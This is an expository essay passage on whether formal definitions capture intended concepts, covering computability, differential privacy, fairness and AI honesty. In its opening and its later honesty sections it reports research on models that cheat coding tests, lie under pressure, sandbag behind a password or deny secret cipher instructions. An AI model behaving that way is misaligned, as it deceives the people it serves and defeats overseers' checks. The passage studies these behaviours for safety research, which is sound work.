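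Three remedies helped. The most direct was to prevent the cheating, for example by fixing the tasks or penalising programs that cheat. Another was to use more varied safety training that included agent tasks. The third, which the researchers called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. This left the wrong labels in place but changed what the model learned from them. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers believe that a model normally associates cheating with being a bad actor, and that permission breaks the association.

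The study shows that a wrong label on a program can affect a model's behaviour far from programming. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers taught the model the tricks and chose tasks where those tricks worked.

### What imperfect tests have achieved

Tests have nevertheless driven much of the recent progress in AI coding, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge in a paper about the weaknesses of tests. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise may come from memorised or copied solutions, but AI systems also do well on better measures. Under stricter tests that Yu and colleagues wrote, the score of the top-ranked system on SWE-bench Verified fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, but it still solved most of the tasks. METR's maintainers accepted a larger share of patches from newer models than from older ones, although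 there is weak evidence that this share rose more slowly than the test scores.

Proofs could replace some of these tests, but someone would have to write the specifications. Ma and colleagues built formal specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. When given these specifications, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on about 95% of tasks, compared with 85% without them. The specifications drew on the official fix and the hidden tests, so part of the gain may come from information that the task description didn't include.

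When Opus 4.8 had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. It could usually prove that its code met the specification, but a panel of AI auditors approved only 56% of the specifications it wrote from the task description and the project's code. In most of the failures, the specification covered only part of what the task required. For example, a specification for sorting might require the output to be in order but not require it to contain the same items as the input.

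## When a formal definition captures the intended concept: computability, privacy and fairness

When a specification for sorting leaves out a requirement, one bad output is enough to expose the gap, because everyone already agrees on what sorting is. Many other concepts had no exact definition until somebody proposed one, and people then had to judge whether it matched what they meant. A proof checker can't make that judgment, because a formal proof connects formal terms to each other, and the concept people started with isn't one of those terms. The logician Georg Kreisel made this point in the 1960s, as Dean and Kurokawa recount in *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021). He wrote that formal rigour means checking that a derivation follows the rules, and that it does not extend to choosing the rules or the concepts.

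People can still gather evidence that a definition captures the intended concept. The definition should agree with their judgment on clear cases and imply the theorems they expect, which is why mathematicians don't count 1 as a prime. It also helps if people who start from different ideas arrive at definitions that cover the same instances. The standard definition of computability does well on all three tests. The leading definition of privacy does well on some, and the exact definitions of fairness conflict with one another.

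### Explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* describes how he thought this should be done. One first uses examples to show which use of the old concept is meant. The logician Alfred Tarski, for instance, defined truth as it applies to sentences, not as in "true friend". Carnap thought the new concept should then be exact, similar to the old one, fruitful and simple. A fruitful concept helps people state laws or prove theorems. Simplicity matters only when concepts do equally well on the other three standards.

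Carnap's similarity requirement allows a new definition to disagree with the old concept on some cases. People once counted whales as fish, and biologists stopped because a concept without whales was more useful to them. Such changes can cause errors when a machine labels cases for people who still use the old concept. If a ship caught only whales, a program that uses the biologists' definition will wrongly answer "no" to someone who asks whether the ship caught any fish and means to include whales.

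Carnap held that no explication was uniquely correct. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving a philosophical problem about it. Carnap replied that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is imprecise.

One of Carnap's own examples supports him. Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible principles about when evidence "confirms" a hypothesis together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap pointed out that "confirms" can mean either that the evidence makes the hypothesis probable or that it makes it more probable than before. A positive test for a rare disease might raise the probability that a patient has it from 0.1% to 5%, which confirms the diagnosis only in the second sense. Some of Hempel's principles concern one meaning and some the other, so separating the two meanings removes the paradox.

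Strawson's objection is stronger when people still need an answer about the original concept. A patient who asks whether a hospital keeps her records private doesn't want an answer about a different property with the same name.

### The Church–Turing thesis

In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who calculated by following rules, and logicians wanted to know what such a person could compute given unlimited time and paper. They called a method effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, needs no insight and produces its result in a finite number of steps. Because "needs no insight" is imprecise, they could not use this description to prove that a problem has no effective method.

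In 1936 Alan Turing proposed an exact definition to replace the informal idea of an effective method. A Turing machine works on a tape divided into squares. At each step it reads the symbol on one square, and a finite table determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which of its finitely many states it enters next. Alonzo Church independently proposed very different definitions. According to the Church–Turing thesis, Turing machines can compute every function that a person can compute by an effective method. The converse is easy to show, because a person can follow a machine's table by hand.

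The Church-Turing thesis gives the halting problem much of its importance. The argument about programs H and D shows that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program halts. If the thesis is true, no person following a rulebook can do so either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) reviews the evidence for the thesis. Every function that people know how to compute by an effective method, and have checked, has turned out to be computable by a Turing machine. Turing machines can also reproduce the known ways of building new computable functions from old ones. Mathematicians have also proved that several other definitions of computability pick out the same functions as Turing's. These include Church's, based on repeated substitution and on recursion, and later ones by Emil Post, Andrey Markov and others.

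Kreisel was not satisfied with this agreement, and asked what rules out a systematic error. People who overlook the same things could all write definitions that leave out the same functions. An earlier candidate, the primitive recursive functions, had already failed in a similar way. A program can compute these functions using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop begins. They seemed a good match because they include addition, multiplication, powers and the test for primes, but they leave out a function that Wilhelm Ackermann described in 1928, which a person can also compute by rote.

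We can prove that there had to be one. If we make a numbered list of all the programs that use only such loops, we can define D(n) as the result of running program n on the number n, plus 1. A person can compute D by rote, since every program on the list finishes. But D differs from program 1 on the number 1, from program 2 on the number 2, and so on, so no program on the list computes D.

The same argument fails against Turing machines. Some run forever on some inputs, so D may have no value for some n. D can then be on the list without contradiction, because it runs forever on its own number. Removing the machines that sometimes run forever would not repair the argument, because no procedure can list exactly the machines that always halt. The definition survives the argument that defeated its predecessor, which is better evidence that it captures computability than agreement among definitions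 alone.

Turing also argued directly from the limits of a person calculating by hand. Such a person can distinguish only finitely many symbols, take in a limited number of squares of paper at a glance and shift attention a limited distance at a time, and only finitely many of their states of mind matter to the calculation. Turing showed that a machine can imitate anybody who works within these limits. He regarded all such arguments as appeals to intuition, and wrote of a closely related claim that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof". Kurt Gödel had found Church's proposal thoroughly unsatisfactory and accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's analysis, though he later doubted that the states of mind must be finite.

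The thesis covers only what a person can compute by following rules. It leaves open whether some physical device could compute more.

### Squeezing arguments

Kreisel found a way to connect an informal concept to a formal one with less reliance on intuition. *Squeezing arguments* (Smith, 2010) explains the general form. The method places an informal concept between two exact ones, a narrow one that is clearly sufficient for it and a wide one that is clearly necessary. Usually this leaves many cases undecided. For example, any man over seven feet is tall and no man under five feet is, but most men fall in between. Sometimes, however, mathematicians can prove that the narrow concept covers everything the wide one does. No cases are then left in between, so the informal concept must cover the same cases as both.

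Kreisel's example was logical validity. An argument is valid if its form alone guarantees that true premises lead to a true conclusion. For arguments in first-order logic, the language of "and", "not", "every" and "some", Smith gives these steps:

1. If an argument has a formal proof, it is valid. The proof is a chain of simple rules, and each rule leads only from truths to truths.
2. If an argument is valid, it has no counterexample in the natural numbers. "Every F is G, so every G is F" is not valid, because F could mean "multiple of 4" and G could mean "even".
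3. If an argument has no counterexample in the natural numbers, it has a formal proof. This is a theorem, which follows from the usual proof of Gödel's completeness theorem.

The steps form a circle of implications, so the valid arguments are exactly those with a formal proof. The first two steps are informal but very hard to doubt, and the third does not rely on intuition.

Smith warns that the argument works only on a concept that people have already sharpened. People's untrained sense of "valid" doesn't settle whether "the cup contains water" implies that the cup contains H₂O, or whether a contradiction implies everything. Once they agree that only the form counts, and that a valid argument is one that never leads from truth to falsehood, their agreement determines which arguments are valid, even though nobody has spelled out where the boundary lies. Kreisel thought that people know more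 about validity after such a proof, but he denied that this made the earlier concept vague.

In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010), Smith applies the method to computability. The narrow concept is Church's class of recursive functions, which a person can certainly compute. The wide one comes from Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii, whose procedures use a finite alphabet and a network of cells that can grow and change shape. Each procedure has a fixed limit on how large a patch of cells it can rewrite in one step, but that limit can be any size, even the size of a galaxy. This is far more than a person could do in one step, so the concept is wide enough to include any effective method. Yet every function it covers is recursive.

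*In Defense of the Unprovability of the Church-Turing Thesis* disputes that Smith's argument is a proof, and one of its authors holds that the thesis is false because human minds can compute more than Turing machines. That would refute the thesis only if people did the extra computing by following rules without insight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more general objection to axiomatic proofs of the thesis, which is that any proof needs premises about effective methods, and somebody has to judge whether those premises are right. This is true of Smith's argument too, but his premise is easier to judge than the thesis. To reject it, a sceptic has to describe a method that breaks one of the limits and that a person could still follow by rote.

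Rescorla (2016), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts the thesis but denies that Turing explained what computing is. Turing machines work on symbols, and somebody has to say which symbols stand for which numbers. If the symbol for n ended in a star exactly when program n halts, a machine could "solve" the halting problem by looking for the star. The obvious remedy is to allow only notations that people can compute, but this uses the concept that the definition was supposed to explain. The objection doesn't affect the labels as long as everyone uses ordinary numerals, but it shows that even the most successful formal definition depends on a sensible encoding.

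### Differential privacy

Hospitals, census offices and companies want to publish statistics about people without revealing anyone's data. Removing names is not enough, because birth date, gender and postal code together identify 87% of people in the United States, according to a finding cited in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (De Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024).

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, limits how much the published output can depend on any one person. A randomised program M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases x and y that differ in one person's record and for any set S of possible outputs,

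Pr[M(x) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) is in S]

A small ε means that the output would have been almost equally likely with or without that record.

Randomised response, a survey method for embarrassing or illegal behaviour, shows how differential privacy works. Each person secretly flips a coin. On tails, they answer truthfully. On heads, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Somebody who has done the thing therefore says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and somebody who hasn't says "yes" with probability 1/4. The larger probability is three times the smaller, and the same holds for "no", so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

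An observer who thought there was a 20% chance that the person had done it would raise this to 43% after a "yes" and lower it to 8% after a "no". The person can always say that the coin determined the answer.

The survey still gives useful totals. If p is the true share of people who have done it, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 350 of 1,000 people answer "yes", the estimate for p is 20%. The coins typically add an error of about 3 percentage points, which falls to about 0.3 points with 100,000 people.

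The definition also implies properties that people would expect of privacy. Nobody can weaken the guarantee by further calculations on the published output without access to the data. Privacy losses from separate releases add up, so an organisation can track the total. If a person answers the same survey question ten times with fresh coins, ε rises to 10 ln 3 and the ratio can reach 3^10, or 59,049, at which point the coins no longer give that person a plausible excuse for their answers.

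#### Programs that a machine can verify as private

By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly label every program as private or not, but programmers can build private programs from parts with known guarantees. Suppose a researcher wants to count the people in a database who have a certain mutation. Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most 1, and adding random noise from the Laplace distribution, with a typical size of 1/ε, is enough to hide that change. For ε = 0.1, the published count would be off by about 10 on average, whether the database holds a thousand people or a million. Two such counts together have ε = 0.2, and making ratios or charts from them does not increase it.

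De Medeiros and colleagues proved these rules in Lean as part of SampCert, a library with more than 12,000 lines of proof. The rules hold for several versions of differential privacy. The team also verified the programs that generate the noise, which had been a weak point in earlier systems. Ordinary programs store decimals with limited precision, and rounding can make an output possible for one database and impossible for a neighbouring one, so a single such output exposes the person whose data differs between them. SampCert avoids this by using whole numbers and exact fractions. Amazon Web Services uses SampCert's verified code, which performs one of its tasks faster than an earlier unverified program did.

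The proofs cover only the program's outputs. If the running time also depended on the data, someone who timed the program could learn something about the data that the proofs do not rule out.

#### What the definition leaves out

A proof of differential privacy leaves some decisions to people. They have to choose ε, since the mathematics doesn't determine how large is too large, and they have to decide what counts as one record. If a film service protects only individual ratings, an observer might still learn that a particular customer loves westerns.

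Differential privacy also has several definitions, and unlike the definitions of computability, they aren't equivalent. One popular version allows the guarantee to fail with a small probability δ. A program that published the entire database with probability δ, and nothing otherwise, would satisfy this version.

The definition also differs from ordinary usage in some cases. An exact count fails for every ε, because someone who knows all the other records could work out the last one. Yet few people would call an exact national population figure a breach of privacy. Conversely, if a study finds that smoking causes cancer and an insurer then raises a smoker's premiums, the definition doesn't count the smoker's loss as a breach, because it would have happened even if the smoker hadn't taken part. This seems right for a definition meant for statistics, since a rule against learning anything about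 smokers would rule out the study.

A larger gap is that differential privacy doesn't cover what happens before anyone publishes statistics. Dwork observes in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that people usually associate a loss of privacy with a failure to control who gets information, where it flows or what they use it for. Differential privacy addresses a problem that remains even when all of that is under control. A company could read its customers' messages, publish only differentially private statistics about them, and still satisfy the definition.

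### Singling out in European law

Legal definitions of privacy are binding but rarely exact. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, does not apply to anonymous data, and it mentions "singling out" as one way to identify a person. Under a technique called k-anonymity, a publisher blurs the data until each person shares a description with at least k − 1 others. An official advisory body concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out, but that differential privacy "may not" do so.

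Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, tested this advice by defining "singling out" precisely. An attacker singles someone out by using the published data to write a description that fits exactly one person in the original database. However, a description can also do this by luck. In a random group of 365 people, "born on 15 March" fits exactly one person about 37% of the time, even if the attacker has seen no data. A more specific description, such as "a vegan concert pianist who speaks Dutch and was born on 15 March", would almost never fit exactly one person by luck. Cohen and Nissim therefore count an attack as successful only if it does much better than a blind guess with an equally specific description.

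By this standard, the advice was backwards, because differential privacy prevents singling out and k-anonymity does not. Suppose a k-anonymous release contains a very specific description that fits ten people. The attacker adds a condition that each person has a one in ten chance of meeting, such as a birthday in a certain tenth of the year. The combined description fits exactly one of the ten with probability 0.9^9, or 39%, whereas an equally specific guess made without seeing the release would almost never single anyone out.

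Nissim helped invent differential privacy, but anyone can check the attack without trusting him. The result's legal force depends on whether the definition of "singling out" fits the law. Cohen and Nissim accept that others might formalise the phrase differently, and that a defender of the advice could say regulators used it to mean whatever k-anonymity prevents. They reply that defining privacy by a technique has failed before.

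Their argument resembles one half of a squeeze. A method that makes all personal data anonymous must work in the easy case where the records are a random sample and the attacker knows nothing else about them. K-anonymity fails even there, so it also fails the legal test if singling out means anything like what they suppose. They don't claim the other half. Passing their test doesn't show that data is anonymous, because a single exact count passes, but a large enough collection of exact counts can single people out.

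### Fairness definitions that conflict

American courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that produces these scores, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for Black and white defendants, because about the same share of those rated high-risk in each group reoffended.

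Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right. She set out exact definitions of fairness, including these:

- Predictive parity: among people rated high-risk, the same share reoffends in each group. This share is the tool's precision.
- Error rate balance: the groups have the same false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk, and the same miss rate, which is the share of reoffenders rated low-risk.
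- Statistical parity: the tool rates the same share of each group high-risk.

Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. In any group,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose that a tool has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in two groups, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 in the first group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 in the second. Counting people gives the same result:

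| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A program can check this tool against each definition without further judgement. The tool satisfies predictive parity but fails error rate balance. It also fails statistical parity, because it rates half of group A high-risk and only a fifth of group B.

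A better tool would still have the conflict unless it never rated a non-reoffender high-risk. If a redesigned tool had a false positive rate of 10% and a miss rate of 20% in both groups, its precision would be 89% in group A and 67% in group B. A judge would then have to interpret a "high-risk" rating differently depending on the group.

In the COMPAS data, which covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, these base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS also missed fewer of the Black defendants who reoffended, which widens the gap. The base rates depend on how reoffending is encoded, because records include only offences that came to official attention. If police detect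 one group's offences more often, the difference between the groups partly results from policing.

Which definition matters more depends on how courts use the score. If a high-risk rating adds two years to a sentence, people in group A of the example above who would not have reoffended serve an average of 0.4 extra years, compared with 0.1 in group B. If the rating brings job training instead, the same false positives give group A extra help. Chouldechova therefore calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. The difficulty is that fairness has several exact definitions, each with reasonable arguments for it. This is different from the concern of some philosophers, who doubt that evaluative concepts can have exact definitions at all.

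The conflict is itself a discovery that people could not have made without exact definitions, so it does not show that formalising fairness has failed. Before the theorem, ProPublica's readers could reasonably expect a less biased tool to satisfy everyone. Chouldechova notes that two other groups of researchers proved closely related results at about the same time. The result is much like Carnap's on confirmation, where a puzzle arose because one word had two meanings. But scientists can use both meanings of "confirm" side by side, whereas a court has to choose one tool.

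The reply is convincing within its limits. The theorem doesn't establish which definition people meant, and they may not have meant any one of them. A legislature could choose a definition, and a program could then label every risk tool in use by that definition. Legislators could at least use the identity to see the consequences of their choice. For example, to bring group A's false positive rate down to 5% at the same precision, the tool would have to miss 80% of that group's reoffenders instead of 20%.

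## Honesty

Given a definition of fairness, a program can test a risk score against it by counting people and outcomes. Honesty is harder to test because it depends on what the speaker believes, and deception also depends on what the speaker is trying to achieve. Researchers have written exact definitions of both but don't yet have a reliable way to find out what an AI model believes or intends.

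### Truth, honesty and deception

A statement is truthful if it is true, and honest if the speaker believes it. It is non-deceptive if the speaker doesn't intend it to give anyone a false belief. Any two of these can come apart, as when someone sells a used car:

| Case | True | Honest | Non-deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller says the brakes are sound, unaware of a leak | No | Yes | Yes |
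| The seller says a mechanic checked the brakes last week, but hides that the mechanic found a leak | Yes | Yes | No |
| The seller thinks the brakes leak and says they are sound, unaware that a relative has had them repaired | Yes | No | No |

The first case separates truth from honesty, and the second separates honesty from non-deception. Truth and non-deception come apart in both.

Definitions of lying differ on whether a liar has to intend to mislead. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) requires that intent. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) counts any statement that a model believes to be false as a lie. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model names Toronto as the capital of France, it has lied only under the second definition.

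### An exact definition of deception

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined deception for structural causal games, which are diagrams of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows from each one to those it influences or informs. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies the definition to a commander who bluffs.

The commander's army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the commander knows which. The commander defends or retreats, and the enemy sees this and then decides whether to attack. The enemy does well by attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone. The commander gets 2 points for avoiding an attack, plus 1 point for defending with a strong army or retreating with a weak one.

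In equilibrium, the commander always defends and the enemy attacks only an army that retreats. A weak commander gets 2 points by bluffing but would get only 1 by retreating and being attacked. The enemy does best by not attacking a defending army, because 90% of defending armies are strong.

One agent deceives another about a proposition if three conditions hold. Here the proposition is "the army is strong", but the army is weak.

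1. The deceiver intentionally causes the other agent's decision. This means that the decision is the deceiver's reason for acting this way, so if it were guaranteed, the deceiver would be content with some alternative. The alternative here is to retreat when weak. If the enemy were never going to attack, a weak commander would get 3 points by retreating and 2 by defending. The commander therefore defends in order to prevent an attack.

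2. The other agent believes the proposition, and it is false. An agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true, and would have acted differently on observing it to be false. The enemy holds back, as it would if it saw a strong army, and it would attack if it saw a weak one.

3. The deceiver does not believe the proposition. The commander would defend in either case, so the commander's action doesn't depend on the army's strength and fails the test for belief.

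The verdict is right, but the third clause holds for an odd reason. The definition treats belief as whatever an agent's choices respond to, which is not quite what people mean by the word. By this test, the commander doesn't believe that the army is weak either, despite being able to see that it is.

Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks the clauses in every possible state of a small game. They also used it during training to reject deceptive policies. In both of their games, an agent trained with this check learned the best honest policy, while an agent trained without it learned to deceive.

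The definition also covers the seller who mentions the mechanic's visit but hides the result. The seller hides the leak to bring about the sale, and would have no reason to hide it from someone who was certain to buy. The buyer acts as if the brakes were sound, and would walk away on seeing the leak. The seller would have mentioned the result if it had been clean, so they aren't acting as if they believed the brakes were sound. All three clauses hold even though everything the seller said was true, because none of them requires the deceiver's statement to be false.

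A different sale suggests that the definition is too broad. Suppose a buyer arrives convinced that a car once belonged to a film star. The dealer knows this is wrong, says nothing and cuts the price to make the sale. If the buyer would have refused the car had they known its real history, the sale again meets all three clauses, but the dealer did nothing to create the false belief. Some people would call this deception, and others would say the dealer only took advantage of a mistake.

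### Belief and intention in a trained network

The program can apply the definition because it has a list of the game's variables and payoffs and can rerun the game with any of them changed. Nobody has such a list for a language model. Researchers can change a prompt and see how the answer changes, but they have to interpret what they see. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that behaviour under such changes can reveal an agent's intentions even when its payoffs are unknown. However, the inferred intentions are guaranteed to match the agent's own only if it responds optimally however its environment changes, which no language model is known to do.

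Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why an animal's beliefs are easier to infer than a language model's. An agent's beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so an observer who knows two of the three can often work out the third. An observer can safely assume that a dog wants food, so its behaviour near an unattended plate shows whether it thinks anyone is watching. A language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain. People also catch liars by noticing actions that contradict their words, but a chatbot can act only by producing more text.

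Some philosophers doubt that models have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a simple argument that they do: models know facts, such as the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. A sceptic can answer that a model might predict the word "Paris" without representing anything about France.

Researchers who need labels usually settle for a behavioural test. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) treats a model as believing something if it consistently asserts it when asked directly. The paper also warns that consistency in answering questions may not extend to other situations. This is a serious limitation for studying lies, because a lying model will misstate its beliefs when asked directly.

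### The MASK benchmark

MASK deals with this problem by asking the same question with and without a reason to lie. It has 1,500 examples, each built around a fact that people can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The test has three steps:

1. A prompt puts the model under pressure to state a falsehood, often by giving it a role such as a company's spokesperson.
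2. In separate conversations, neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, two further prompts ask about it indirectly. If the answers are inconsistent, MASK records that the model has no belief.
3. Another language model translates each reply into a value, such as "above 5%". A program then compares the values. If the answer under pressure contradicts the belief, MASK labels it a lie, and it records evasive answers separately.

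A model that wrongly says "below 5%" every time is inaccurate but honest.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models for lying in early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46% of cases. Models trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more. People wrote the prompts to elicit lies, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the models lie in ordinary use.

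The final comparison is mechanical, but it depends on inputs that are not. Human labels for 150 examples matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. The researchers also asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, using prompts that removed the pressure, and its replies matched the labels in 83.6% of cases, excluding evasive answers. This is fairly good evidence that the labels measure something real, though about one in six conflicts with the model's own answer.

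MASK presents models with situations in which a false answer could plausibly mislead someone. It doesn't measure intention, but assumes that a model that gives a false answer means to mislead. It also considers only explicit falsehoods, so the seller's true remark about the mechanic would pass.

### The shortage of labelled examples

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet show that a deception detector works, because testing one requires examples that people can confidently label deceptive or honest. They are most concerned about strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. They find that the existing examples have at least three other explanations.

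A model that gives a false answer may be responding by reflex. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice, and it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, habit is the more likely explanation. Researchers can run similar tests on models, but they need to investigate each case separately.

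A model that says something false may be playing a role, and an actor who says false things on stage isn't deceiving the audience. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether some classified documents are secure after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that they were, and described its own ramrod posture and steady voice as a novelist would. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would.

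The prompt may also have changed what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, the researchers found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. But after MASK prompts, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always restored its usual identity. If Gemini came to believe that it was Qwen, then its false answers about its identity were honest.

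Other cases don't fit any simple label. Researchers gave Gemma 3 a multiple-choice question about viruses. The user in the prompt claimed to be building a bioweapon and demanded a single-letter answer. Gemma often chose a wrong answer and told the user that it had done so deliberately. A test that compared this answer with Gemma's answer to a neutral question would label it a lie, but an answer meant to fool the user would not have come with that admission.

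Human deception is also hard to label. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) describes a well-known dataset for which researchers paid people to write reviews of imagined hotel stays. The researchers knew which reviews were invented, but inventing a review for a researcher is different from trying to fool a customer.

#### Labelling lies without intentions

Wang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by leaving intention out of their definition of a lie. They argue that when a model knows more than its supervisors, a developer's best hope of checking it is to compare its statements with its beliefs. If the model doesn't know that a statement is false, studying the model cannot reveal the error.

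In one experiment, researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to follow secret instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny knowing about them. One encrypted instruction told the model to arrange its answer as scrolling updates, and it did. It could not have followed the instruction without reading it, so its denials contradict what its behaviour showed it knew. This is much stronger evidence of dishonesty than two conflicting answers would be.

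In another experiment, they trained a model to solve maths problems well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the model might have been lying, or it might have believed its wrong answers. They had the model continue the conversation in the user's voice, and this simulated user rejected 77% of the wrong solutions but also 40% of the correct ones, so the evidence remained unclear.

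Smith and colleagues had considered using known falsehoods, but they expected role-play and changed beliefs to cause problems there too. Those problems do remain, but the cipher experiment shows that researchers can largely avoid them by choosing beliefs that affect what a model does.

#### Newer datasets

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or hide something. They found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 models that state a belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One model believes that its user is a woman. It says it has no information about the user's gender when asked directly, but when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form "je suis allée".

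They acknowledge that this approach is circular. Showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases from lies they can detect in some other way. A detector that does well on these cases might still miss lies from a model that hides its beliefs better.

Other researchers have looked for lies that were not created for an experiment. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often give false answers about these subjects but occasionally answer correctly. The correct answers show that a model has the information, but not which answer it believes. When asked to classify its own answers as true or false, the same model did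 nearly as well as an uncensored model, which is better evidence of what it believes.

In *The Point of No Return* (2026), models play bluffing games, give investment advice and sell cars in situations where deception would benefit them but nobody asks them to deceive. The labels depend on what the models do. In a bluffing game, a program can compare a model's claim with the hidden information to find that it is false. The rewards suggest a motive, but a learned habit could produce the same false claim.

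The largest of these datasets has about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) describes one task in which the model reads that its developers will delete it if its chess rating passes 1200, and must then find a checkmate in two moves. The rules of chess determine whether its answer is right but not whether a wrong answer is deliberate, so the researchers compare the answer with the one the model gives without the threat.

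Their first labels came from comparisons like this. GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information about each case and changed about 25% of them. Many of the original labels for flattery marked random changes of answer as lies. GPT-5's labels often matched human labels better than the original ones did, but the human check covered only about ten examples per category, and the researchers say they find even their best labels hard to trust.

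Hopkins and colleagues trained detectors on half of their lie types and tested them on the other half. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5. The detectors reached 0.95 on the types they were trained on but only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. Without better labels, it is hard to tell whether the detectors learned what particular kinds of lie look like or learned the wrong thing from the faulty labels.

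### Reading beliefs from inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, might reveal the missing beliefs directly. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label such as "true" or "false" from the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used probes to study models playing historical figures. A model playing Aristotle will say that the Sun orbits the Earth. The researchers scaled the probe's readings so that typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1. Training a model on a character's answers raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. Training that makes models broadly misaligned raised the scores of some harmful falsehoods by 0.28.

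This suggests that a model playing a role usually keeps its own view of the facts, which weakens the worry that prompts change beliefs, at least for historical facts. But it doesn't make the role-play problem any easier, because an actor and a liar both say things they believe are false. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that their probes might measure only something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

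#### When a probe has two possible meanings

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how easily a probe can measure the wrong thing. A prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it correctly to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always the same. A probe trained only on these conversations could learn to detect either one, and its accuracy on further conversations with allies wouldn't show which.

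For a model that always deceived rivals, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, measured in the model's final layer. It ranked the bits almost perfectly backwards, as a probe for the expected answer would. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the information was still there, although the first result alone could have suggested that the model had lost or hidden the truth. The second probe may not be reading a belief either, since the prompt stated the bit and the probe may have found a stored copy.

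#### Results on models trained to lie

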